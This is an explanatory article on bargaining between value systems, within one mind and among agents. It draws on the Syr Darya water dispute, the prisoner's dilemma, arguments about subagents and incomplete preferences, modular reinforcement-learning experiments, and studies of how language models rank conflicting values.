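# Cooperation and conflict between value systems, within one agent and among many

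## Value systems, agents and the two cases compared

A value system is a set of goals or standards that is consistent enough to rank outcomes as better or worse. Most people hold several at once, and any group holds more. Researchers study when two value systems can both gain from a compromise, and why available compromises so often fail to happen. Their main tools come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists apply these tools to self-control and trade, and philosophers apply them to people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

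The comparison between a mind and a society is old. In the *Republic*, Plato matched the three parts of the soul (reason, spirit and appetite) to the rulers, soldiers and producers of a city, and held that a soul or a city is well ordered when each part does its own work. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave a mechanical version of the comparison in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes a mind as many simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself.

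### One person and one river

Suppose Maria, an architect, cares about her career and her two children, and must divide her evenings between them. On a typical day she leaves the office early with a drawing unfinished and answers messages about it through dinner. Both the drawing and the dinner go badly. If she stayed at work until she was done on three evenings a week, and switched off her phone on the other four, both her work and her family would be better off. She has known this for a year, but on any given evening one more message seems harmless.

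The Syr Darya rises in the mountains of Kyrgyzstan and flows down to Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan. Abbink, Moller and O’Hara (2005), in *The Syr Darya River Conflict*, traced the quarrel over its water to the seasons. Kyrgyzstan wants to store the summer flow behind its dam at Toktogul and release it in winter, to make electricity for heating. The countries downstream want the water in summer, for their cotton. Under Soviet rule planners in Moscow settled the matter: Kyrgyzstan let out 75 percent of the year's water in summer and received coal, gas and power in winter. After 1991 nobody could give that order. The three states signed barter agreements to much the same effect, all three broke them, and during the 1990s the summer share fell to 45 percent on average. Farmers ran short of water in summer, and the winter releases sometimes flooded land downstream. (With two countries downstream there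 are really three parties. For most of what follows they can count as one.)

Maria's evenings and the river have the same structure. Two sets of goals depend on something they must share. Each side pursues its own best course, and both end up worse off than under an arrangement they could reach. More than one such arrangement is possible, so the two sides may agree that a deal is better than none and still disagree about which to make. Maria could give the office two evenings or three, and a cubic metre of summer water could be exchanged for more coal or less.

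### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value system | A set of goals or standards, consistent enough to rank outcomes | Maria's care for her children ranks a quiet dinner above an interrupted one, and either above no dinner together |
| Subagent | A part of an agent that has goals of its own and some influence on what the whole does | The sales department of a company |
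| Utility function | A number for each outcome, such that the agent prefers options with the higher expected number | Quiet dinner 10, interrupted dinner 6, no dinner 0 |
| Pareto improvement | A change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off | Maria mutes advertising mail at dinner: the children gain and her work loses nothing |
| Pareto frontier | The outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible | Every evening goes wholly to work or wholly to home, so one more for either is one less for the other |
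| Fallback point | What each party gets if no agreement is reached | Kyrgyzstan heats with its own winter hydropower, and the cotton fields go short in summer |

A value system is only a ranking, whereas a subagent also influences behaviour. A moral theory that someone half believes and never acts on is a value system but not a subagent. AISafety.info's *What is a subagent?* gives the examples of a company, whose employees have their own goals, and a person who feels that one part of her wants something while other parts get in the way. It adds that an AI agent may also contain subagents, in which case its designers would have to align those with human values too.

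The "expected" number in a utility function is an average weighted by probability. With the values in the table, a coin toss between a quiet dinner and no dinner is worth 5, so Maria's care for her children favours the certain interrupted dinner, which is worth 6. Multiplying all three numbers by ten would lead to the same choices, so a 6 for Kyrgyzstan and a 6 for Uzbekistan do not show that the two are equally well served. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the moral theories that a person finds plausible as parties to a negotiation, without assuming that the theories share a zero or a unit.

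They also give an example with three options. Option A is worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, option C is the reverse, and option B is worth 0.7 to each. All three lie on the frontier, but a coin toss between A and C does not, because it gives each party 0.5 on average and B gives both more. An option on the frontier can still be unfair, since A leaves the second party with nothing.

The fallback point, which bargaining theorists usually call the disagreement point, rules out any agreement that would leave some party worse off than no agreement. It also determines who needs the deal more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a party that stands to gain little from agreement is in the stronger bargaining position.

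### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of why parties stay at the fallback when a better outcome is available. It dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story that gave it its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two bank robbers held in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent.

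The same entry gives a second version about trade. Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it. The Syr Darya barter is an exchange of this kind. Suppose each side values what it holds at 1 and what the other holds at 2. The first number in each cell is Kyrgyzstan's payoff.

| | Downstream sends fuel | Downstream keeps its fuel |
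|---|---|---|
| **Kyrgyzstan releases water in summer** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Kyrgyzstan stores water for winter** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the fuel comes, Kyrgyzstan gets 2 by releasing the water and 3 by storing it. If the fuel does not come, it gets 0 by releasing and 1 by storing. Storing is better either way, and keeping the fuel is likewise better for the downstream side. Both sides end up with 1, although both could have had 2. Neither can do better by changing only its own move, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Whatever the exact numbers, a game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player ranks cheating a cooperative partner first, mutual cooperation second, mutual cheating third and being cheated last.

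On the real river, Kyrgyzstan must release its water in summer and hope for fuel in winter. By then the downstream countries already have their cotton, so they have less reason to send the fuel. Abbink and colleagues tested whether particular officials were to blame for the failures by having people play the three states in a laboratory over many rounds. The payoffs were estimated from real data, and contracts could not be enforced. The players also found it hard to establish cooperation, especially in years of low water. A laboratory game simplifies negotiations between governments, but the result is evidence against blaming the negotiators alone.

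The states have since kept making short-term deals. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Trades Electricity for Water in Bid to Mitigate Summer Drought Risks* (2025) describes a protocol under which Kyrgyzstan receives winter electricity in return for storing water. Another protocol covered July and August 2026, according to Trend's *Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan sign summer water-energy supply protocol* (2026). Vecherniy Bishkek's Russian-language *Страны Центральной Азии согласовали режим работы водохранилищ* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 five Central Asian states agreed on reservoir schedules for the coming winter. Signatures are weak evidence that the states will deliver, since the failed agreements of the 1990s were signed too. Still, parties that renew a bargain each season are playing a repeated game rather than a single one.

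The same dilemma can arise within one agent. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine Jane, who wants to give away her savings and is equally torn between two moral theories. Total utilitarianism counts every additional happy life as a gain and favours a fertility charity. Anti-natalism holds that it is bad to bring people into existence and favours contraception. Both theories count bed nets against malaria as somewhat good. Suppose that each theory has a representative in Jane's deliberations who controls half the money. In the paper's scoring, a theory gets 10 if all the money goes to its own cause, −10 if it all goes to the opposite cause, and 3 if it all buys bed nets. If each representative funds its own cause, the effects cancel and both theories score 0. If both choose bed nets, both score 3. If only one chooses bed nets, its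 theory scores −3.5 and the other scores 6.5. The payoffs are ranked as in the river case, so each representative does better by funding its own cause whatever the other does, and together they waste Jane's savings.

It is unclear whether real people contain such distinct value systems. Maria's evenings fit the pattern only if her ambition and her care for her children each determine how she spends part of them. In *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, the philosopher Kavka (1991) challenged the common assumption that one person's choices are much easier to theorise about than a group's. In *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated*, Kavka (1993) defended the idea that a person can face a prisoner's dilemma alone.

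### Where the two cases differ

Kyrgyzstan owns a dam and Uzbekistan owns gas, and each keeps what it owns if talks fail. This gives each a fallback that the other cannot simply take away. Separate agents can often walk away as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prisoner's dilemma with a third move, staying out, which gives both players a payoff between those of mutual cheating and mutual cooperation. In the river table that might be 1.5. Mutual cheating is then no longer stable, because either side does better by leaving. Cooperation is still not guaranteed, because cheating a willing partner yields 3. But a party that can leave need not put up with the worst treatment, and its partners have to offer it at least what it would get on its own.

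States that share a river can leave a treaty but not the valley, so their remaining option is to depend less on each other. Uzbekistan planned about 2.5 billion cubic metres of new storage to hold winter releases for summer, compared with 14.5 billion at Toktogul. Abbink and colleagues judged this too little for self-sufficiency and of real use only in dry years. Even so, it improved Uzbekistan's position if cooperation failed, and it weakened the position of Kazakhstan, which had favoured cooperation and found that its policy depended on Uzbek consent.

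Subagents share one body, which changes what each has reason to do. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) models a person as an impulsive self called Hot, a calmer self called Cold and a central "Ego" that divides the budget between them. Hot and Cold both enjoy everything the body consumes, whichever of them paid for it. In one example, Hot would spend 70 percent of the budget on a temptation such as chocolate if it were alone in charge, and Cold would spend 40 percent. If Ego gives Hot 55 percent of the budget and Cold 45 percent, Hot spends its whole share on chocolate, because Cold's purchases already cover the ordinary goods, and Cold buys no chocolate. Each acts more extremely than it would alone, but the person as a whole spends a moderate 55 percent on chocolate. The result is a theorem about idealised consumers, but it illustrates Ego's power in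 such a mind, since Hot and Cold have only what Ego allots them and cannot take it elsewhere.

It is also much less clear what happens inside one agent when there is no agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that only the agent as a whole can act, so there may be no fact about what the parts would get without a deal. The theorist has to choose a fallback, and that choice can change which deals are acceptable even if the theories rank the outcomes as before. Suppose that Jane comes to find total utilitarianism three times as likely as anti-natalism. Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a share of the money in proportion to her confidence in it, so without a deal 75 percent goes to fertility and 25 percent to contraception, for scores of 5 and −5. The utilitarian representative would now refuse to put everything into bed nets, which is worth only 3 to it. It could accept 40 percent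 for fertility and 60 percent for bed nets, which gives 5.8 and −2.2 and is better for both sides than the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider using the worst available result for each theory as the fallback. That would be −10 for each, and both representatives would then accept putting everything into bed nets.

Psychology may offer a more natural fallback for ordinary inner conflicts. In a model by Henkel (2021), two selves with different attitudes to time compete for control of the agent. If they fail to negotiate something better, they fall back on the expected outcome of that contest, so bargaining power comes from being able to take control. The Stanford Center on Longevity, summarising research on a "want self" and a "should self", advises people to strike a deal with the want self because it can override the should self at the moment of decision. Maria, for example, has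 all day to reason in favour of her resolution about her phone, but she breaks it when the screen lights up.

Subagents also share a memory, which makes bluffing difficult. Maria's ambition can hardly convince her that a deadline is tighter than she knows it to be. The rest of the mind can also change them. If Maria takes a quieter job and finds new friends, her ambition may fade within a few years, whereas Kazakhstan has no comparable way to change Uzbekistan's desire for cotton. A subagent that gives way this year may therefore be too weak next year to make the others return the concession, and it cannot protect itself by leaving. It can usually still obstruct the others through guilt, distraction or work done badly. This is a difference of degree, since employees can resign from a firm and a small country may have nowhere to go. But in general the parts of a mind are less able to leave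 than separate agents are and have less secure property, so they depend more on whatever divides up the mind's time and attention.

### Openness and authority

While Moscow ruled the river basin, the exchange of summer water for winter fuel worked for years. The parties did not need to trust each other, because Moscow could hold both to the deal. But Moscow also had its own interests. Abbink and colleagues note that Stalin had drawn the borders to create water-rich and water-poor republics, so that their disputes would force them to ask Moscow to intervene. The irrigation that the exchange supported also helped dry up the Aral Sea, a loss that the terms of the exchange did not account for.

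The river example shows that cooperation between value systems needs two things. One is openness to many values, which means being willing to count interests that the original bargain left out and to keep admitting new ones. The other is a power strong enough to hold them all to an agreement, which Thomas Hobbes called Leviathan. The two are hard to combine because every newcomer is a reason to reopen the terms, and a power that can punish breaches of the agreement can also keep newcomers out. Some theorists nevertheless expect strong minds and strong societies to end up with both, in what they call a cosmopolitan Leviathan.

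## Why one agent may behave like a group with different goals

The forecast that a strong mind will become a cosmopolitan Leviathan assumes that one mind can contain subagents with different value systems. Kavka argued that this is possible for people. The usual model in economics excludes it because each agent has only one utility function. Arguments for modeling an agent as divided are based on the logic of preferences, the limits of what a brain can compute, and simulations of programs that learn.

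### A committee with vetoes

The standard defence of the single utility function rests on coherence theorems, which show, under various assumptions, that an agent whose choices fit no utility function wastes resources or lets others exploit it. In the simplest case, the agent's preferences form a cycle. Someone with a mushroom pizza might pay a penny to swap it for pepperoni, another to swap pepperoni for anchovy, and a third to swap anchovy for mushroom. They would then have the pizza they started with and three pence less.

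In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described an agent that never loses money in this way and still seems to have no utility function. The agent won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. An indifferent agent would make either trade if it were free. This agent's preferences are instead incomplete, meaning there are pairs of options it does not rank.

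In Wentworth's pizza example, an agent prefers either pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and both toppings to just one. Between pepperoni alone and mushrooms alone, it prefers whichever it already has. A committee of two would behave the same way if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushrooms, and each could veto any trade that made things worse by their own standard.

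| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the committee has a plain cheese pizza and someone offers it mushroom. It accepts, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. The mushroom member then vetoes any swap from mushroom to pepperoni. If pepperoni had come first, the pepperoni member would have vetoed a later swap to mushroom. In either case, the committee would accept a pizza with both toppings. No series of trades can return it to a pizza it gave up, because no member ever accepts a loss.

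Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, provided the preferences contain no cycles. Each option is a point in a space with one axis for each member, placed so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. The order dimension is the smallest number of axes that makes this possible. It is two for the pizzas, and it can be infinite when there are infinitely many options.

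The committee model can also explain choices that depend on history. A financial market can be efficient, meaning that it offers no sure profit, and still have no utility function. Its response to an offer depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which depends on earlier trades. The traders will not spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market keeps whatever distribution it has, much as the pizza agent keeps its topping. Human choices depend on history too, and Wentworth conjectured that people are approximately committees of this sort. If someone could scan a whole brain and calculate the preferences in it, he would bet on finding several optimisers in negotiation rather than one. He offered no evidence from actual brains and left extending the idea to choices under uncertainty as an open problem.

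Unanimity may seem a strange rule for a mind. One commenter on Wentworth's essay observed that in weak-willed people, groups of drives seem to struggle for control without any consensus. Another replied that a decision needs agreement only from the parts strong enough to block it. On that reading, Maria's care for her children can block a move abroad but can't stop her from answering one more message.

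### Selling the vetoes

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members of such a committee can all gain by contracting to give up some of their vetoes. In its example, John and David share a pizza and receive a few random offers to exchange it for another. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza.

| Pizza | David | John |
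|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So John promises to allow the first swap, and in return David promises to allow the second. The pair now ranks all five pizzas, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

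Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that over many evenings they expect 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. David gains 2 points from each swap to anchovy and loses 1 from each swap to pepperoni, so he would expect to lose 20 points under the contract and should refuse it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery, held when the contract is signed, that decides whether David's promise takes effect. If the probability is one third, he expects to give up anchovy 20 times rather than 60. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas are then replaced by pepperoni, the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and each man gains 20 points.

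The trick works wherever an agent prefers B to A but ranks a third option, C (here, anchovy), against neither. Unranked options can't be treated as equal, because anchovy would then equal both mushroom and pepperoni, which are unequal. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern of preferences strong incompleteness and argue that preferences without it already amount to a utility function. By that test, the agent in the 2019 example already had a utility function, with 0 for cheese, 1 for either single topping and 2 for both, plus a slight reluctance to swap. Since strong incompleteness always allows a beneficial contract, they conclude that only a single utility maximiser is stable.

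They present this as a sketch and list several gaps. John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and their bargaining over the terms must not break down. They also ignore the future when they trade but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. The model also depends on the contract being binding, and the states on the Syr Darya signed profitable contracts and then broke them. Once John has let the anchovy through, David would rather keep it, so something in the committee must be able to stop him.

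### Planning ahead with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. He hopes to design AI systems that people can reliably shut down, and the argument threatened his proposal because it uses incomplete preferences. He argued that the waste comes from the short-sighted veto rule, and that an agent can avoid waste without ranking everything. Under his alternative rule, called Caprice, the agent compares the whole sequences of trades open to it and discards any sequence whose result is worse than another's on at least one of the agent's utility functions and better on none. It may then choose at random among the remaining sequences.

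Suppose the agent holds the mushroom pizza and knows that it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni. Mushroom scores 1 and 2 on the two scales, and pepperoni scores 2 and 3, so the rule excludes keeping the mushroom. The agent accepts the anchovy. It may then keep it or trade it for pepperoni, since neither is better on both scales. The agent has avoided the waste without a contract, and it still does not rank anchovy against pepperoni.

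Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain future as a lottery. If there is an even chance that pepperoni will be offered later, accepting the anchovy is a gamble, and the agent can compare that gamble with the mushroom it has. If it fails to rank the two, neither choice is clearly a mistake. An agent that cannot look ahead will sometimes miss the pepperoni, but it will not know that it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

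The argument for contracts keeps some force when something other than the agent accounts for later consequences, for example when evolution or a designer shapes a short-sighted agent. But Thornley pointed out that even then, a full ranking does not always help. Suppose an agent has no ranking between A and B and picks A with probability *p*. In half of all cases, picking B would have led to an improved version of A, and in the other half, picking A would have led to an improved version of B. The chance that the agent ends up with something worse than it could have had is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so a fixed preference for either option would change nothing. If picking B led to the improved outcome in 60 percent of cases instead, a fixed preference for B would reduce the chance to 40 percent.

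Another commenter suspected that Caprice merely completes the agent's preferences one decision at a time, because an agent that has turned something down must later refuse anything worse. Thornley accepted that this could happen once the agent had faced a wide enough range of choices, but that might take a very long time or never happen. Sami Petersen later gave a formal defence of incomplete preferences that does not depend on the size of the decision problem. An agent that follows his rule could not have done better, given what it knew and valued.

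Thornley and Petersen have the stronger argument about rationality, because an agent that plans ahead can leave options unranked without ending up worse off by its own standards. A rational agent may therefore behave like Wentworth's committee, but it need not. The committee's members do face pressure to merge into one utility maximiser when they are short-sighted but can sign binding contracts.

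### Limits on computation

Natural selection can produce conflict between the parts of an animal even when it acts only on the whole animal. This is surprising because a drive that works against the rest of the animal ought to lower the animal's fitness, and selection ought to remove it. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyzed mathematically which decision-making structure best serves a single purpose under natural physiological limits. They found that the best structure can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with each other.

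An invented example shows how this is possible. An animal at the edge of a clearing should go out and feed if the benefit of the food is greater than the expected harm from the danger. Suppose that no circuit in its brain can take in both facts. One circuit registers the food, another registers the danger, and the legs respond to the sum of their signals. The best arrangement is for the food circuit to push forward with a strength equal to the benefit, and for the danger circuit to push back with a strength equal to the harm. If the benefit is 6 and the harm is 4, the sum is 2 and the animal goes. If the benefit is 3 and the harm is still 4, the sum is −1 and it stays.

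Every decision is correct, although neither circuit tracks the animal's welfare. The food circuit pushes towards the clearing even when going there would be fatal, and if it pushed less hard, the sum would be wrong. A circuit with access to both facts could subtract one from the other, and there would be no conflict to explain.

So the argument depends entirely on its premise that computation is limited. Livnat and Pippenger proved that an optimal system can contain conflicting agents, but their proof doesn't establish how severe the limits must be or how often real brains face them. Computers have different limits, which more computing power may loosen, but every computation still uses resources. *Selection processes for subagents* (2022), an online essay, conjectures that a limit on circuit depth, the number of steps that must follow one another, could favour several agent-like modules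 working side by side. Such modules might help when the right action depends on a hidden fact and must be taken quickly.

Genetic damage is another limit that may favour a divided mind. Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, compared two designs built from three modules. In the unitary design, all three connect directly, so a harmful mutation in any of them changes what the animal does. In the modular design, two advisers each recommend an action, and a third module carries out whichever recommendation is closer to its own standard. Suppose the right action is 10 on some scale. One adviser recommends 10, but mutations have shifted the other adviser's recommendation to 14 and the third module's standard to 11. The third module still picks 10, because 10 is closer to 11 than 14 is, so the animal acts correctly even though two of its three modules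 are damaged.

Bisin and Iantchev proved that in a stable environment a population with the modular design grows faster in the long run than one with the unitary design, even if the modular design saves no energy. Much of the modular population has advisers that disagree, but almost all of it behaves alike. In a changing environment the unitary design can respond more precisely, so the modular population grows faster only if its precision exceeds a critical level. Disagreement between advisers also helps when conditions change without any animal detecting it. Some animals then act on one recommendation and some on the other, so the population does not depend on a single response.

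Other economists, whose work Bisin and Iantchev discuss, explain inner conflict as a remnant of choices our ancestors faced. On that view, it serves no purpose now. In the modular model it is still useful, but the advisers disagree because mutations have made at least one of them inaccurate. Their disagreement is more like two doctors differing over a diagnosis than Maria's conflict between her career and her children, so the model gives only indirect support to the idea that one mind can hold several value systems.

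Competition for resources creates a more direct conflict of interest. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a brain in which a coordinator divides limited resources among competing systems that perform different tasks. Each system has private information about how much it needs. If parts of a real brain also have such private information, they can exaggerate their needs despite sharing a memory, like departments asking a manager for larger budgets.

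### One learner for each need

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more. If an agent has several needs, programmers usually combine them into one reward. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested what happens if each need has its own learner.

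The agents moved about a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. An agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or body water, which started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Each level rose when the agent stood on the matching resource and otherwise fell by 0.004 per step. If an agent stayed on one resource for 1,000 steps, its other three levels would each fall by about 4 points, so it had to keep moving.

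One agent had a single neural network and earned reward by bringing all four levels closer to their targets, as measured by one combined formula. The other, the modular agent, had four smaller networks, each rewarded only according to its own level. Every network scored each possible move by estimating the reward to come. The modular agent added up its four networks' scores for each move and chose the one with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and learned within a single life of 30,000 steps. Dulberg and colleagues tuned the discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts, to suit the single network and used the same value for the modular agent.

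The first difference was in how much random exploration each agent needed. A learning program that always takes what currently looks best may never discover anything better, so programmers make it move at random for a while. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random moves from 100 percent to 1 percent over a period that they varied between 1 and 10,000 steps. The single network did better with longer periods. The modular agent did well with any of them, and with a period of one step it equalled or beat the best single networks. They attribute this to each module leading the agent to places that are new to the other modules. If the water network favours going south more strongly than the food network favours going north, the agent goes south, and the food network learns about an area it would never have led the agent to.

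The agents also responded differently to a shock. At step 15,000, the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. Over 50 runs, the modular agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single-network agent lost control of those levels and did not clearly recover.

The formula for the combined reward probably accounts for some of this second result. It measures the single agent's overall need by raising the four distances from target to the fourth power, adding them and taking the square root. If one level is 2 away from its target and the rest are on target, moving that level to a distance of 1 lowers the overall need from 4 to 1, which earns a reward of 3. If the fourth level is clamped 15 away from its target, the same improvement lowers the overall need from about 225.036 to 225.002, which earns roughly 0.03, some ninety times less.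 The corresponding module would still have earned 3. A single network that learned from a plain sum of the four drives would have avoided this problem, but the 2022 experiment did not include one. The finding on exploration does not have this weakness.

A fuller study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), reported both advantages in various simulated environments. It also reported that modular agents coped well as the number of needs increased, and attributed this partly to more efficient representation, because a network that serves one need has less information to represent.

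Later papers have cited these results more than they have tested them. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes the modular design but uses a single undivided agent for a problem with two resources. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists the modular agent as a promising extension of the theory. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses the results as evidence for keeping objectives separate, along with findings that error signals differ between individual dopamine neurons. It also acknowledges that having several drives does not by itself require several rewards, because a fixed formula can combine the drives into one number.

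That concession is the best objection to the argument from learning. If one number can express the whole agent's goals, its division into modules may only make learning easier, without reflecting different underlying values. The experiments are also early and small, using a million parameters, far fewer than the AI systems of 2026 have. They don't establish whether language models contain anything similar.

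### Are the parts really agents?

All three arguments use words like "committee" and "selfish", and a sceptic can reply that the parts of a mind are much too simple to be agents. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* noted that a part counts as an agent only if it makes sense to explain its behaviour by beliefs and desires. If such explanations are already crude for a whole person, they are unlikely to work better for part of a person.

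This objection defeats Wentworth's argument as a claim about what is inside an agent. A single line of code that accepts an offer if it adds a topping and takes none away can reproduce the choices of his first pizza agent, but it has no members and no vetoes. An agent may also leave two options unranked because it lacks the information or time to compare them. The committee is still a correct, and perhaps convenient, description of the agent's choices.

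Part of Livnat and Pippenger's argument still holds, because it concerns components that a system actually has. But a component can conflict with another and still be very simple. In the animal at the edge of the clearing, the food circuit takes a measurement and moves the legs. Calling the circuit "selfish" summarises which way its signal pushes the animal, but anyone who knew the wiring could predict the animal's behaviour without that word.

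The argument from learning holds up best. Each of Dulberg's modules has its own reward, learns from experience which moves increase it, and influences every step the agent takes. Without the other three, it would steer the body towards its own resource. That makes it a subagent, though a very limited one. The experimenters built the modules in, so their result is evidence that an agent made of subagents can learn well, but only weak evidence that subagents would form in an agent that nobody had divided. The modules also never negotiate. The agent adds up their scores by a fixed rule to choose each move, and no module can make another an offer or hold it to a promise. Applying bargaining theory to a mind requires assuming parts with more abilities than these, and at some point that means treating goals as if they were people.

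## Do language models contain competing value systems?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer users well. Unlike Dulberg's modular agent, it has no separate networks for separate goals. But developers want it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and some write such principles into a document called a constitution. When the principles conflict, researchers can record both the model's behavior and its internal activity. This makes language models a good place to look for subagents that nobody designed.

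### Ranking, viewpoints and bargaining

The claim that a model has competing values can mean three things. The weakest is that the model ranks values, so it tends to favor one when two conflict. An agent with a single utility function does that too. Evidence for such a ranking would be that the model keeps favoring the same value when researchers change details that should not matter, such as the wording of a question.

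A model might also represent several viewpoints at once. The evidence would be text or internal activity in which an observer can distinguish several positions on the same question. A model could do this without having subagents, just as a novelist can represent the viewpoints of a dozen characters without sharing any of their goals.

The strongest claim is that parts of the model bargain with each other, so that one value gives way on one matter in return for prevailing on another. Suppose an office manager asks a model whether to add the staff's home addresses to a contact list and whether to delete the old visitor logs. Adding the addresses scores +4 for helpfulness and −1 for privacy. Deleting the logs scores +4 for privacy and −1 for helpfulness, because someone occasionally needs them.

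| How the model decides | Addresses alone | Logs alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy always comes first | Leaves them out | Deletes them | Leaves out the addresses, deletes the logs |
| Helpfulness always comes first | Adds them | Keeps them | Adds the addresses, keeps the logs |
| It adds up the points | Adds them | Deletes them | Adds the addresses, deletes the logs |
| The two values bargain, and each can veto a change | Leaves them out | Keeps them | Adds the addresses, deletes the logs |

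If the values bargain, they accept the two changes only together, because each change alone would hurt one of them. Making both changes leaves each value 3 points better off. John and David made the same kind of exchange when they gave up vetoes over each other's pizzas.

The evidence for bargaining is that the decision about the addresses changes when the logs are also at stake. Neither a fixed ranking of values nor a sum that scores each matter separately would produce that change. A mixed record of wins is not evidence of bargaining, because a model that only adds up points also gives each value one win.

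### Which value wins

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which he arranged in a circle so that opposing values face each other. In one scenario, an upstream country plans a project that would secure its dominance of the region but devastate its downstream neighbours' ecosystems. This sets power against universalism, the concern for all people and for nature. Another language model, GPT-4o, then scored each answer on a six-point scale for how strongly it expressed a given value.

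The models' priorities in such conflicts differed from those they gave in a standard questionnaire, which asks about each value separately. Relative to the other values, benevolence rose by 0.64 points on average and tradition by 0.78, and both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by 0.99 (in nine models) and universalism by 0.53 (in eight). Some difference is expected, because a questionnaire lets a model approve of every value without choosing between them. But it means that nobody can tell from a questionnaire which value a model will put first in a conflict.

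Priorities moved again when the prompt demanded an immediate choice and forbade compromise. Security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models. Assigning the model a role had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to argue for one side, argue for the other, or decide without taking a side. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest when the model argued for the value and lowest when it argued against it. This is weaker evidence of changing values than it may seem, since arguing for a value on request does not require holding it. Even when the prompt invited criticism of self-direction or universalism, none of the ten models gave a negative verdict on average.

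How closely a model's choices match its stated values also depends on the answers it is allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. When models had to pick a side, agreement varied widely, and for one large Llama model it was about 0.2. That model's correlation rose to about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When the models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

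That last drop does not show that the models contradict themselves. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave few other answers, too few to support a reliable ranking. A neutral answer might mean that the model leaves two values unranked, as Wentworth's committee did with pepperoni and mushroom. It might also be a sensible reply to a vague question, because whether honesty matters more than privacy depends on the situation. Either way, forcing a choice can make a model appear to have a ranking that it lacks.

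*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports that models' economic preferences change with how the options are presented. It warns that someone could exploit a model whose choices form a cycle, as in the pizza trades that end where they began.

When a model has priorities, they may be strict or allow trade-offs. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how models and 150 people chose between patients who needed a transplant. Models and people agreed when one patient was the better candidate in every respect. When the considerations conflicted, models often did not weigh a patient's serious crimes against having children to support or drinking habits, although people were willing to. This looks like a strict ranking, in which no amount of a lower-ranked consideration can outweigh a higher-ranked one.

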